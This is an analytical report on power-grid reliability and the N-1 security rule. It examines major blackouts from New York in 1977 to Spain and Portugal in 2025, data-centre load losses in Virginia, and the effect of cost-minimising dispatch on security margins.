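The events that led to New York City's 1977 blackout began at 8:37 p.m. on July 13, when lightning struck two 345 kV lines on shared towers north of the city. The resulting switching also cut off a nuclear unit at Indian Point and a connection to the west, so Consolidated Edison lost about 1,300 MW of supply. No customers had lost power yet, but the utility had to prepare for the next failure.

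Lightning struck again about 18 minutes later and disabled more of the connections to the north. The power the city was importing then overloaded the remaining lines. Dispatchers at the statewide power pool urged Consolidated Edison's operator to cut off some customers, but the operator tried other measures first. At 9:19 an overloaded line sagged into a tree, and by 9:36 the whole city was dark. About 9 million people lost power, some for more than a day.

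The second strike came before anyone could reasonably have finished adjusting the grid, and the N-1 rule does not protect against that. But the operator then had about 40 minutes to disconnect enough demand to save the rest of the city. The blackout happened mainly because the operator did not do what the rule required after the first loss.

### The western United States, August 1996

On August 10, 1996, the Pacific Northwest was sending large amounts of power south to California in hot weather. Early in the afternoon, the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that runs much of the region's transmission grid, lost two 500 kV lines without any interruption to supply. At 3:42 p.m. a third 500 kV line sagged into a tree, and its flow shifted to parallel lines and overloaded them.

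Five minutes later, one of those lines tripped, and 13 generators at the McNary dam on the Columbia River began to shut down. Power swung back and forth between north and south. The swings grew until the western grid broke into four parts, and about 7.5 million customers lost power.

The council of western utilities that investigated found that Bonneville had been operating for more than an hour in a state where losing that one line would start a cascade. Bonneville did not know this because nobody had adequately studied the grid with that combination of equipment out. Any ordinary N-1 list would have included the loss of that line, but operators were relying on studies that assumed different equipment was in service.

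Operators might have missed the danger even if they had run a new study and tested the right failure. When engineers later simulated the event using the standard model of the western grid, the swings died away because the model misrepresented how generators, controls and loads would respond. Engineers revised the model and began checking it against recordings of real disturbances.

### Continental Europe, November 2006

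On the night of November 4, 2006, the German operator E.ON Netz switched off both circuits of a 380 kV line over the river Ems so that a cruise ship could pass underneath. The operators had planned to do this at 1 a.m. on November 5 but did it about three hours earlier at the shipyard's request. They judged from experience that the grid would remain N-1 secure, without calculating it.

It did not. More power moved onto a line connecting E.ON Netz to a neighboring operator, RWE. The two companies had chosen different protection settings for their ends of the line, and E.ON Netz did not know RWE's setting was lower. About half an hour after the switching, E.ON Netz tried to reduce the flow by changing connections at a substation. Its operators again relied on judgment instead of a calculation, and the change increased the flow. The line tripped at 10:10 p.m.

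Within half a minute, the European grid had split into three areas. The western area was short of nearly 9,000 MW of power, and relays disconnected customers to stop the frequency from falling further. More than 15 million households lost power. Operators reconnected the three areas in less than 40 minutes and restored power to most customers within two hours.

UCTE, then the association of continental grid operators, gave two main causes: E.ON Netz had not met the N-1 criterion, and the operators had coordinated poorly. Better information about RWE's relays would have helped, but E.ON Netz could have found the danger by doing the required calculation and asking RWE for the correct limits.

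### Great Britain, August 2019

The British case is different because the operator appears to have followed the rule. At 4:52 p.m. on August 9, 2019, lightning struck a 400 kV line north of London. Protective relays cleared the fault in about a tenth of a second, and the line was back in service some 20 seconds later. The grid had plenty of transmission capacity to manage without the line.

But the disturbance also affected generators. Unstable voltage controls cut the Hornsea One offshore wind farm's output by 737 MW, and a 244 MW steam turbine tripped at the Little Barford gas power station. Many small generators on local networks also disconnected, because the disturbance triggered relays meant to shut them off when they are separated from the main grid. Two gas turbines at Little Barford then shut down. In total, the grid lost almost 1,900 MW.

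The system operator, National Grid ESO, was holding about 1,000 MW of fast response, enough to cover the largest single loss it was required to prepare for. The frequency fell to 48.8 hertz, and relays cut off about 1.1 million customers, or 5 percent of demand. All had power again within about 45 minutes, but some train services took much longer to recover.

Ofgem, the energy regulator, did not find that the operator had broken any requirement in a way that contributed to the outage, but it criticized how the operator checked that new generators would behave properly. The two large power stations had not met the grid technical code's requirement for ride-through, the ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance. Their owners each agreed to pay £4.5 million.

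The lightning strike was an ordinary listed contingency, but the list did not include the simultaneous loss of several generators that the strike caused. A planner who removes one line from the model and leaves everything else connected will miss this kind of failure, however often they run the calculation. The same gap was central to the 2026 disconnections in Virginia, where demand dropped off instead of generation.

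### Two lapses, two blind spots and a gap in the rule

| Blackout | Was the grid N-1 secure just before the cascade? | Did the operators know its condition? | Was the initial failure on an ordinary N-1 list? | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1977 | No, after the first lightning strike | In part | Yes, if the list included lines on shared towers | Not following the rule |
| Western US, 1996 | No, for more than an hour | No | Yes | Lack of knowledge |
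| Northeast, 2003 | No, from just after 3:05 p.m. | No | Yes | Lack of knowledge |
| Europe, 2006 | No, after the line was out for the ship | No, because they had not calculated it | Yes | Not following the rule |
| Great Britain, 2019 | Yes, by the standard then in force | Yes, apart from how generators would react | Yes for the line, no for the generators | The rule's assumptions |

By this count, two of the five blackouts happened mainly because operators didn't follow the rule, two because they lacked knowledge, and one because the rule itself was inadequate. The labels are partly a matter of judgment because the categories overlap. FirstEnergy broke NERC's policies in 2003 by neglecting the tools that would have given it the knowledge it lacked, and E.ON Netz lacked knowledge in 2006 because it skipped a calculation.

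It is less debatable that four of the five grids did not meet the N-1 criterion when the cascade began. The operators of three of those four believed the grid was secure or had no reason to suspect otherwise. Adding more failures to the contingency list would not have corrected that belief.

A stricter N-2 dispatch might still have helped by leaving more spare capacity on the lines. In Ohio, for example, the grid might have withstood the second line failure as well as the first. But FirstEnergy's operators would have known no more about the failed lines, and the third failure came only nine minutes after the second. Operators can use the time that extra margin gives them only if they notice that the margin has shrunk.

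### What a comparison grid would reveal

Grids were outside the rule in four of the five blackouts, but how strongly this suggests that breaking the rule is dangerous depends on how often grids are outside it in ordinary hours. The four-to-one split implies that a large blackout is about 400 times as likely in an insecure hour as in a secure one if grids are insecure 1 percent of the time, but only four times as likely if they are insecure half the time. The investigations examined the hours before each blackout and did not measure how often grids are insecure in ordinary hours.

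NERC partly tracks whether grids stay inside the rule by counting how often operators exceed the limits that protect against a cascade over a wide area. In the eastern and Québec grids, operators exceeded such a limit for more than 10 minutes once in 2024 and a record 38 times in 2019. The 2019 count came largely from one company that had upgraded its software after finding that its operators could not always tell when they had exceeded a limit. Earlier counts are therefore probably too low.

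None of the 38 cases in 2019 turned into a major blackout. This would be expected even if the limits were well chosen, because exceeding a limit does harm only if the wrong piece of equipment then fails before the operator corrects the problem.

Even complete records of insecure hours would not isolate the effect of the rule. Grids are more likely to be insecure on hot days, during storms and when several lines are already out, and blackouts are more likely at those times for other reasons too. The five cases are also a selected group, because large blackouts attract public investigations and hours spent outside the rule without a failure usually don't.

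A fair test of the rule would need a second grid with the same weather, equipment and demand, run by an operator who ignored the rule. No large grid could serve as that comparison, because they all follow some version of N-1. Comparing the years before and after 1965 doesn't solve the problem. As utilities agreed on common criteria, they also built stronger connections, bought better computers and installed automatic load shedding, so any change in blackouts could have come from those.

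Simulation is the nearest substitute. The 2003 investigators put Eastlake 5 back into their model and compared the real afternoon with one that differed only in that respect. Researchers could rerun many ordinary days with and without the N-1 constraints, add random failures and count the cascades. The result would depend on how well the model represented relays, generator controls and tall trees, and in each of these five blackouts at least one such detail differed from the operators' assumptions or models.

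## What goes wrong when every listed failure is covered?

In Britain in 2019, a lightning strike on a line also knocked out generators that the operator had expected to stay connected. Two later events were similar but larger. On April 28, 2025, generators in Spain disconnected one after another because the voltage was too high, and all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. On July 22, 2026, data centers in northern Virginia drawing almost 4,000 MW disconnected from the grid after a fault on one line, and the grid recovered within minutes.

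The Iberian blackout cut off 25,638 MW of demand in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, according to Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025). Operators had restored Portugal's transmission grid by 12:22 a.m. the next day and Spain's by 4:00 a.m. ENTSO-E, the association of European system operators, set up an expert panel to investigate. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls the event Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years and the first of its kind.

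### Why voltage rises when lines are lightly loaded

Reactive power, measured in megavars (Mvar), flows back and forth as electric and magnetic fields in equipment build up and fade. It delivers no net energy, but supplying it raises the local voltage and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A heavily loaded line absorbs more reactive power than it supplies, while a lightly loaded line does the opposite. Voltage therefore tends to rise when lines are lightly loaded, and nearby equipment has to absorb the surplus reactive power.

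In Spain, nuclear, coal, gas and large hydroelectric plants were required to vary how much reactive power they absorbed to hold the voltage steady. Under a 2014 royal decree, wind and solar plants instead absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. A solar plant that halved its output also halved its absorption, even if the voltage was already too high. Operators could also connect shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power, but they mostly had to switch them by hand.

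The American research institute EPRI reviewed the blackout under contracts with Iberdrola and Endesa, two large Spanish generating companies. According to its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), almost no other grid with so much wind and solar power runs those plants this way. Spain's grid therefore depended heavily on conventional plants, and few were running on April 28. One unit in Andalusia, in the south, became unavailable the evening before, and Red Eléctrica, the Spanish system operator, replaced it overnight. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) reports that the operator ran security assessments in the morning and decided it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. EPRI found that fewer voltage-controlling units were scheduled that day than on any other recorded in 2025.

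### Damping the oscillations

At 12:03 p.m., power and voltage on the Spanish grid began to oscillate about 0.6 times a second. The oscillation lasted almost five minutes, and the voltage swings reached 30 kV at the worst-affected substations. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) traces it to a probable control fault at a solar plant in the province of Badajoz. At 12:19 a slower oscillation began, of the type in which power moves between the western and eastern ends of the European grid.

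Red Eléctrica followed a procedure agreed with its French counterpart. Its operators connected more lines, cut exports to France by a total of 1,300 MW and to Portugal by 545 MW, and fixed the flow on a direct-current link at 1,000 MW toward France. The oscillations died away. EPRI doubts that these measures addressed the underlying cause, but ENTSO-E's panel judged that they had damped the oscillations.

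These measures also raised the voltage. The extra lines supplied reactive power, and lower exports left the existing lines more lightly loaded. Most of the cut in exports came from solar plants in the south, which had made the cheapest offers to reduce output, and as their output fell they absorbed less reactive power. The oscillations had also pulled the voltage down, so the operators had disconnected some shunt reactors to raise it again.

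The operators began reconnecting reactors at 12:22, when the voltage started to climb. By 12:32 about 58 percent of the country's reactor capacity was in service, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), and the operators did not have time to connect the rest by hand. They also asked a gas plant in Andalusia to start up, but it needed an hour and a half.

### Twenty-seven seconds

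During the minute after 12:32, large wind and solar plants reduced output to follow their schedules. Many small generators, including rooftop solar panels, also dropped out. Red Eléctrica could not see most of them and observed only an unexplained rise of about 434 MW in the demand on its grid. The voltage kept rising, and then larger plants began to disconnect:

| Time | Event | Condition of the grid |
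|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer carrying 355 MW from wind and solar plants trips in Granada | Nearby voltage rises from about 418 to 424 kV |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants producing 727 MW disconnect in Badajoz | Last readings at one substation were 430 to 434 kV |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants producing at least 928 MW begin to disconnect in five provinces | Frequency starts to fall visibly |
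| 12:33:19 | The peninsula falls out of step with the rest of Europe | Automatic load shedding begins as frequency falls |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip | Frequency is about 48.5 hertz |
| 12:33:24 | The Spanish grid collapses | Voltage is close to zero three seconds later |

The Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 Mvar. When it tripped, the grid lost that absorption, and the lines that had carried its power north became more lightly loaded. Both changes raised the voltage and brought other plants closer to their own disconnection settings.

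A simple model shows when such a loop becomes unstoppable. Suppose every megawatt of lost generation raises the voltage by *a* kilovolts, and every extra kilovolt causes *b* megawatts to disconnect. An initial loss of L megawatts then causes a further loss of a × b × L, which causes another, and so on. If a × b is less than 1, the losses shrink at each step and add up to

total loss = L ÷ (1 − a × b)

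Each megawatt lost raises the voltage by *a* kilovolts, and each extra kilovolt disconnects *b* megawatts. If *a* × *b* is 1 or more, the losses continue until no vulnerable generators are left. In Granada, losing 355 MW raised the nearby voltage by about 6 kV, so *a* was roughly 0.017, and the loop would sustain itself if *b* reached about 59. This is only a local estimate, since *a* and *b* vary from place to place and the voltage was already rising for other reasons. But the second and third groups of trips removed more than 1,600 MW within about two seconds.

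Load shedding made the voltage problem worse. The lost generation lowered the frequency, so relays disconnected about 2,000 MW of hydroelectric pumps at 49.5 hertz, then more pumps, then other customers. This reduced the power shortage, but it also lightened the load on the lines, which raised the voltage and caused more generators to disconnect. Meanwhile, the direct-current link continued to send 1,000 MW to France, because operators had fixed its flow to damp the oscillations.

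The cascade was also too fast for Europe's official scale for classifying incidents, which counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds. Spain's voltage was more than 10 percent above normal for 16 seconds, according to *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), a repost of part of the panel's final report.

### A limit too close to the relays

Most European operators keep their 400 kV grids below 420 kV, but Spain allowed up to 435 kV. Under a 2020 ministerial order, generators connected to the 400 kV grid had to withstand 440 kV for at least an hour, so the highest permitted voltage was only 5 kV below the level at which some plants could legally disconnect. Meyer-Tien's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* gives the permitted disconnection levels as 435 or 440 kV, which would leave some plants with no gap.

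Five kilovolts is just over 1 percent of 435 kV, and measurement errors can be larger. Red Eléctrica therefore wants owners to set their relays more than 2 percent above the required level. A relay set at exactly 440 kV that reads 2 percent high will disconnect its plant when the true voltage is about 431 kV, which is within the operator's limit.

Many of the plants also measured voltage away from the 400 kV grid. Groups of wind and solar plants often share a substation on a 220 kV network, which a transformer connects to the 400 kV grid. The transformer has adjustable taps that change the ratio between the two voltages, so they can raise the voltage on the 220 kV side when the grid's voltage is low. If they raise it by 6 percent and the grid then recovers to 418 kV before the taps move back, the voltage on the plants' side is about 244 kV instead of 230, just under the 245 kV limit for that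 side. Red Eléctrica inferred that slow tap changes of this kind caused the first trips. EPRI also considers this likely, since the voltage at some points rose by more than 15 kV in 30 seconds.

The voltage on Red Eléctrica's network therefore differed from the voltage at the plants. As with the relays at Niagara in 1965, the grid could be within the operator's limit but already past the limit that triggered automatic disconnection.

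### Had Spain passed the N-1 test?

According to the trade publication Digital Substation, the panel's final report found the system N-1 secure on the morning of the blackout in all the operators' coordination calculations. Power Peak Digest, summarizing the earlier factual report, similarly says that the regional center that checks the operators' plans had found no N-1 violations. These findings cover planning for the day and do not establish that the grid was still secure at 12:32, after the oscillations and the changes in exports.

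Even so, the first trip was an ordinary failure, since a grid of Spain's size regularly has to cope with losing 355 MW. Afterward, the voltage near Granada was 424 kV, and the last readings in Badajoz were still below 435 kV. By those measurements, for the next 19 seconds the remaining grid was within its limits, as the criterion requires. It then failed because the plants' relays did not match those limits.

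A standard contingency calculation assumes that the other generators stay connected and do what the rules require. Red Eléctrica's press release *The SO presents its report* (2025) explains that the company's daily calculations made the second assumption, that all plants met their obligations.

*The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) proposes adding the relays to the test. For each possible failure, the method simulates how the grid and its controls respond and calculates the voltage at every overvoltage relay over the time the relay takes to act. Albustami and Taha tried it on four standard test grids and on a 2,000-bus grid that reproduces the Iberian mechanism. It flagged every failure that caused a second trip within that time, and no plant it classed as safe went on to trip. These were simulations, and the researchers knew every relay setting. ENTSO-E's panel had serious difficulty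 getting good data from several Spanish generating companies and local network operators even after the blackout, so a real operator could not yet run the test with the same confidence.

### Who was to blame?

The Spanish government published its account on June 17, 2025. A committee chaired by the energy minister prepared it from information that companies supplied voluntarily. The committee asked 67 of them for permission to publish their data, and only one agreed without conditions (Government of Spain, *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee*, 2025). So outsiders can check only part of the evidence. Power Technology, citing Reuters, reported that the committee held Red Eléctrica's parent company, Redeia, partly responsible for miscalculating the mix of power stations needed that day.

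Red Eléctrica replied the next day that the events "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion". In its report, the company numbered the failures from N-1 (the first oscillation) to N-12 (the loss of a nuclear plant). Its operations chief, Concha Sánchez, said there would have been no blackout if conventional plants had controlled the voltage as required.

Red Eléctrica's list of twelve events is a weak defense, because the N-1 rule is meant to stop one failure from causing the next. By the company's own account, each disconnection raised the voltage and led to others, so most of the later events on the list were consequences of the earlier ones. The oscillations had ended about ten minutes before the Granada trip, and European rules require an operator to make the grid secure again in its new condition as soon as possible.

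Red Eléctrica counts the conventional plants' failure to absorb enough reactive power as N-3, but that was not a sudden failure either. Enlit reports that ENTSO-E's panel found similar mismatches between expected and actual absorption earlier. The operator could have planned for the plants to absorb less than the rules required, but it would have had to pay for more plants to run.

The generating companies blamed Red Eléctrica for scheduling too few of those plants. Their association, aelēc, commissioned a study from the consultancy Compass Lexecon and the Portuguese research institute INESC TEC. The two organizations estimated that Spain had only 60 percent of its usual margin for absorbing reactive power that day, and that Andalusia had 7.5 percent of its potential, according to Strategic Energy's *"The blackout could have been prevented," states the latest aelēc report* (2025).

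All three parties had a stake in the answer. ENTSO-E's panel was more independent, since experts from two unaffected grid operators led it, but assigning liability was outside its mandate. It found no single root cause, and its evidence supports complaints against each side. Some conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than their reference amount, but the rules required them to match that amount only 75 percent of the time, did not say how fast they had to respond, and set no financial penalty for falling short. According to Digital Substation, at least ten of the disconnections violated the applicable requirements.

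Whoever was legally at fault, Red Eléctrica's tests assumed that every plant obeyed the voltage rules, and some plants did not. The panel's recommendations would narrow the difference between the tested grid and the real one. They include making wind and solar plants control voltage actively, keeping 400 kV grids between 380 and 420 kV across Europe, and checking the settings of protective relays at every site.

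### One line in Ashburn, Virginia

The disturbance in Virginia began at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, when part of a 230 kV line pulled loose from its fitting and caused a short circuit. Dominion, the local utility, suspected that badly tightened bolts had made the fitting overheat. According to *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a presentation that includes Dominion's findings, the relays cleared the fault within two or three cycles of the alternating current, at most a twentieth of a second.

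Circuit breakers usually try to reconnect a line shortly after a fault, because many faults, such as those caused by lightning, clear by themselves. This fault did not clear, so each attempt caused another brief fault. The breakers tried several times over about 80 seconds before locking the line out of service. All the protection on Dominion's grid worked as designed.

Northern Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centers. When the grid's voltage moves outside a set range, their power supplies disconnect from the grid and switch to batteries, then to on-site generators. At 7:56:33 the first wave of data centers, drawing 2,970 MW, disconnected. The sudden loss of demand raised the voltage, and a second wave of 1,099 MW followed at 7:57:40, which PJM attributes to the high voltage. The second wave also came ten seconds after the last attempt to reconnect the line, so some data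 centers may have been reacting to the repeated faults.

The published measurements of the loss do not match:

| Measurement | Before (MW) | After (MW) | Drop (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand across all of PJM | 99,984 | 96,205 | 3,779 |
| Demand in Dominion's zone | 17,448 | 13,579 | 3,869 |
| Sum of the two waves | – | – | 4,069 |

Adding up the waves counts all the load that disconnected at any point. The difference between two readings of total demand is a net figure, so it also reflects load that had already returned and ordinary changes in other customers' use. Some battery systems reconnect quickly once the voltage recovers, which could account for a gap of 200 or 300 MW between the two figures.

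But that explanation cannot be complete. PJM recorded its lowest demand at 7:56:45, almost a minute before the second wave in Dominion's timeline, and by then demand had fallen about 800 MW more than the first wave accounts for. PJM and Dominion may have sampled their meters at different times or divided the waves differently. Their August presentation did not reconcile the figures, and Dominion described its findings as preliminary.

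### Why Virginia recovered

Generation exceeded demand by almost 4,000 MW, which raised the frequency to 60.092 hertz. PJM ordered generators to reduce output and brought its imbalance back within the permitted range in nine minutes; NERC allows 30. The data centers returned to the grid within half an hour. PJM reported no significant effect on reliability, and the batteries and backup generators worked as their owners intended.

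The frequency rose so little partly because the whole eastern grid shared the surplus, but voltage had to be controlled nearby. Automatic equipment disconnected several capacitor banks, which supply reactive power, and operators switched on two shunt reactors, which absorb it, within four minutes. Generators stayed connected and adjusted automatically. In Dominion's examples, one close to the data centers absorbed 266 Mvar and one farther away absorbed 150 Mvar.

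In Spain, by contrast, the plants that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection left the grid less protected against the next. Virginia lost demand but kept its generators. A larger loss of load there could still be harmful. The two main groups of data centers in northern Virginia have peak loads of about 4,250 and 2,190 MW. Together, these are more than one and a half times the load lost in July, though the two groups may not peak at the same time.

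### The earlier disconnections

Similar events in Dominion's zone removed about 1,500 MW each on July 10, 2024, and February 17, 2025. NERC investigated the first, and its findings help explain why so many data centers act together. The details are in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a POWER Magazine opinion article by Shalin Savalia, who designs data center power systems at Amazon Web Services.

In 2024 a failed lightning arrester caused a permanent fault on a 230 kV line. The breakers at the two ends tried to reconnect the line at different times, so the area experienced six faults in 82 seconds. Each lasted no more than 66 milliseconds, but the voltage fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal. Most of the lost load, about 1,260 MW, disconnected on the third dip. Many data centers had controls that counted voltage dips and switched to backup power after three in a minute. They then had to be reconnected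 by hand, so much of the load stayed off the grid for hours.

It makes sense for one building to count dips, since repeated disturbances may be a sign of worse to come, and for a utility to try several times to reconnect a line. But whoever chose the data centers' settings had not coordinated them with the utility's reconnection sequence, and companies had copied the same designs from site to site.

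Other grids have had the same problem. Brandon Owens, who runs an energy data platform, lists four events in Ireland in which data centers reduced demand after transmission faults. The reductions grew from 74 MW in January 2022 to 387 MW in May 2025. In Texas, faults near one large industrial site repeatedly removed 400 to 700 MW of demand between 2020 and 2023. The site's ride-through improved after engineers changed the settings of its motor drives and other controls, which suggests that changing settings can prevent at least some of these losses.

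### When failures are not independent

Suppose an area has 40 data centers that each use 100 MW, and each has a 5 percent chance of disconnecting after a nearby fault. On average, a fault removes 200 MW. If the data centers behave independently, the chance of losing ten or more, which is at least 1,000 MW, is about 1 in 48,000. If they all have the same settings and are exposed to the same voltage dip, they either all stay connected or all disconnect. The average loss is still 200 MW, but one fault in 20 now removes all 4,000 MW.

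Real data centers fall between these extremes, because their equipment varies and the dip is shallower farther from the fault. The example still shows why each site's record of staying connected is a poor guide to the risk to the grid. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault disconnects many sites. The Spanish plants were also less independent than they would appear on a list of separate generators, since many had relays set close to the same voltage and all were on a grid where the voltage was rising.

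Contingency lists already include some failures that share a cause, such as lightning disabling two circuits on the same tower. Shared settings are harder to identify than shared towers, which anyone can see. The settings sit inside equipment the operator does not own, and the owner can alter them without any visible change to the grid.

An operator who knew the settings could add "this line, and all the load that its fault would disconnect" to the list and dispatch the grid to survive it. That would require equipment to hold down the voltage and enough generators with room to reduce their output quickly. Reserve held to replace a lost power station would not help, because the generators would have to produce less. The alternative is to require customers' equipment to stay connected during the fault, so that a line failure does not also disconnect load.

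Riding through also has a drawback, because the data center has to tolerate a disturbance that its designers meant to keep out. POWER Magazine's article acknowledges that some existing sites cannot do this without major changes. Switching to a battery costs the owner almost nothing, while a computing failure can be very expensive, so the owner has little reason to accept more risk for the grid's benefit unless a rule or contract requires it.

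### Ride-through rules for data centers

Regulators had begun to act before the July 2026 event. On May 4, NERC issued its highest level of alert, calling for better models, studies and protection for what it calls computational loads, mainly data centers and cryptocurrency mines. Recipients had to respond by August 3, but the alert was not an enforceable standard. On July 16, six days before the disconnections in Virginia, FERC ordered NERC to file mandatory standards by the end of the year.

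The new standards passed their final industry ballot in October. They would apply to sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). In November, NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

The drafts for this first phase, as Wharton described them in August, covered the terms on which data centers connect and the data that planners need, including how each site responds to a disturbance. This phase does not set a minimum for ride-through, which NERC expects to add in 2027. NERC took a similar path with wind and solar plants, whose electronic controls also used to disconnect them during minor faults. It started with voluntary guidance and moved to mandatory standards later.

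Texas has moved faster: its own ride-through requirements for large electronic loads took effect on August 1, 2026. When planners doubt a data center's settings, ERCOT advises them to assume that the site will disconnect if the voltage falls below 75 percent of normal for 20 milliseconds, and that it will not return during the simulation. An owner who can show that the site performs better gets a more favorable model. Owners therefore have a reason to disclose their settings, and until they do, the planners' simulations include the simultaneous loss.

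## Does cost minimization wear away the margin or exploit gaps in it?

Texas planners assume the worst about a data center until its owner proves otherwise. Dispatch software minimizes cost, so it uses whatever capacity the stated limits allow and adds no such caution of its own. This could harm security if the limits in the model are wrong, or if growing demand gradually uses up spare capacity that no rule protects. Companies might also look for flaws in the rules and profit from them.

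### Why the cheapest dispatch sits at a limit

In the three-bus case, the outage limit on line 1-2 holds the cheap generator to 240 MW. Sending 239 MW would also be secure, but it would cost $40 an hour more, so the solver goes all the way to 240. At the cheapest dispatch, every limit satisfies

shadow price × unused capacity = 0

Either a limit has no unused capacity or loosening it slightly would save nothing, so cost minimization pushes the dispatch to a security limit only when that limit raises the cost. If the load were 200 MW instead of 300, the limit would have 40 MW to spare and a shadow price of zero.

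Suppose a hot afternoon has lowered line 1-2's true emergency capacity to 230 MW, but the software still uses 240. The dispatch sends 240 MW from bus 1, and if line 1-3 trips, line 1-2 has to carry 10 MW more than its true capacity. A correct dispatch would cost $8,800 an hour instead of $8,400, so the mistake looks like a saving of $400 an hour. The same 10 MW error on line 2-3 would have no effect, because its true capacity would be 250 MW instead of 260, and no single outage puts more than 240 MW on it.

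Without cost minimization, the mistake on line 1-2 would rarely matter either. If the flow after the outage were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 240 MW, it would exceed 230 MW about 4 percent of the time. But the solver puts it at 240 MW in every hour when the limit binds.

A limit set 10 MW too low is easier to find than one set 10 MW too high, because it costs $400 an hour and so gives somebody a reason to check it. Setting the limit too high costs nothing until a line fails.

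### Dispatches that break the AC equations

The linear DC model introduces a known error into every dispatch that relies on it. Baker (2019), in *Solutions of DC OPF are Never AC Feasible*, gave a short proof that its solutions never satisfy the AC equations. In the DC model, total generation equals total load, but on a real grid generation has to exceed load because lines lose some power as heat. No set of generator outputs can satisfy both conditions. Adding an estimate of losses to the load doesn't fully solve the problem, because the DC solution also holds every voltage at its nominal magnitude, and the AC equations do not balance at those voltages and angles.

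In 5,000 simulated cases on a 14-bus grid, Baker found that the gap between DC and AC generation widened as load increased, so the DC model is least accurate when the grid is busiest.

The proof does not say how large the violations are. Li and Hedman put losses at 1 to 4 percent of demand, and operators normally allow for them. Van Boven and Baker (2025), in *Bus Type Switching to Reduce Bound Violations in AC Power Flow*, tested what else goes wrong. They took 10,000 random load patterns on each of three test grids, dispatched the generators with the DC model, and then solved the AC equations with those outputs. The table gives the share of cases that stayed within the limits on voltage and reactive power:

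| Test grid | No repair | Generators at a reactive limit stop holding their voltage | Some generators also change their voltage to correct other buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 4.5% | 47.6% | 54.2% |
| 57 buses | 0% | 13.7% | 72.5% |
| 300 buses | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The repairs in the table leave the market's dispatch unchanged, except for one generator that covers the remaining mismatch. They helped even on the 300-bus grid, where they removed 92 percent of the reactive power violations but at most a third of the voltage violations. The study did not include repairs for overloaded lines.

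A case can fail without being close to collapse. In one 14-bus example that broke nine limits, the worst voltage exceeded its upper limit by 1.8 percent of its nominal value. After the repair, only that violation remained, and it had shrunk to 0.4 percent.

Operators have other ways to repair a dispatch. They can adjust transformers, switch lines or shunt devices, change transfers with neighboring areas, or run the DC calculation again with tighter limits. They also reduce the error beforehand by starting from the grid's measured condition. In the procedure that Li and Hedman describe as standard industry practice, the software first runs an AC contingency analysis. It then works out how much real power each line can carry, given the reactive power already on it:

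usable MW = √(rating² − reactive flow²)

A line rated at 500 megavolt-amperes (MVA, which measures real and reactive power together) that carries 140 Mvar of reactive power can carry 480 MW of real power. The optimization then calculates only the changes from the flows that the AC analysis found. If it changes the flow on a line carrying 400 MW by 20 MW, the linear approximation applies only to the 20 MW. The software then repeats the AC contingency analysis on the new dispatch.

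*Enhanced Energy Management System with Corrective Transmission Switching Strategy. Part II* (2018), the companion to Li and Hedman's paper, tested the procedure on a model of the Polish grid. The new dispatch reduced the total overload that the listed outages would cause from 434.7 MVA to 0.9 MVA. Computing a dispatch from scratch with the plain DC model gives much worse results. *A Linear Outer Approximation of Line Losses for DC-based Optimal Power Flow* (2021) found that models that included losses produced fewer and smaller violations than the plain model, but still produced some.

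*Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness of Mixed Integer DC Optimal Power* (2025) reports that when the optimizer can also choose which lines to open, it sometimes picks a layout that cannot be repaired because the AC equations have no acceptable solution for it.

Using the right equations does not remove the problem entirely. Johnson and Shin also tested an AC solver that stopped early, at a tolerance of one part in 10,000 instead of one in 100 million. Restoring a valid dispatch still required adjusting generators that made up an average of 6.1 percent of total capacity. One likely reason is that a dispatch already at several limits has no room for even a small numerical error.

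The AC check catches errors in the DC model because it uses different equations, but it misses a wrong rating because it uses the same rating as the dispatch. The errors that mattered most in past blackouts were of this second type, and involved the relays at Niagara in 1965, the Ohio line ratings that ignored tall trees in 2003, and the disconnection settings of Spanish power plants in 2025.

### Does the grid drift toward its limits?

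The grid itself changes over years, much more slowly than dispatch, which changes every few minutes. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007), in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts*, argue that economic and engineering pressures balance each other, keeping a grid close to the point where large cascades become likely. When a grid has plenty of spare capacity, blackouts are rare, so its owners see little reason to pay for upgrades, and growing demand uses up that capacity. When the grid is heavily loaded, more frequent blackouts prompt upgrades.

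A simple model shows why loading matters so much. Imagine 1,000 components that each fail when their load reaches 1. Their starting loads are spread evenly between some minimum and 1. A disturbance adds 0.0004 to every load, and each failure adds another 0.0004 to all the others. If the starting loads run from 0.6 to 1, on average one component is within 0.0004 of failing, so each failure causes about one more. Raising the minimum packs the components more closely below the limit:

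| Average starting load | Further failures caused by each failure | Chance that nothing fails | What cascades look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 61% | They die out quickly |
| 0.8 | 1 | 37% | Their sizes roughly follow a power law |
| 0.9 | 2 | 14% | All 1,000 components fail 80% of the time |

This is the same threshold as in the model of Spain's voltage cascade, where losses stopped shrinking once each caused another of equal size. Dobson and colleagues call it the critical point.

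The components in this model have no wires between them, so the researchers used a simulation called OPA to represent a grid. Each cascade starts with random line failures. OPA then redispatches the generators with the DC model and gives every line that reaches its limit a chance of failing too, repeating these two steps until no more lines fail. Between cascades, demand grows by about 2 percent a year, and the lines involved in any blackout get slightly higher limits. In one run, average line loading settled at about 70 percent, although nobody had set that as a target.

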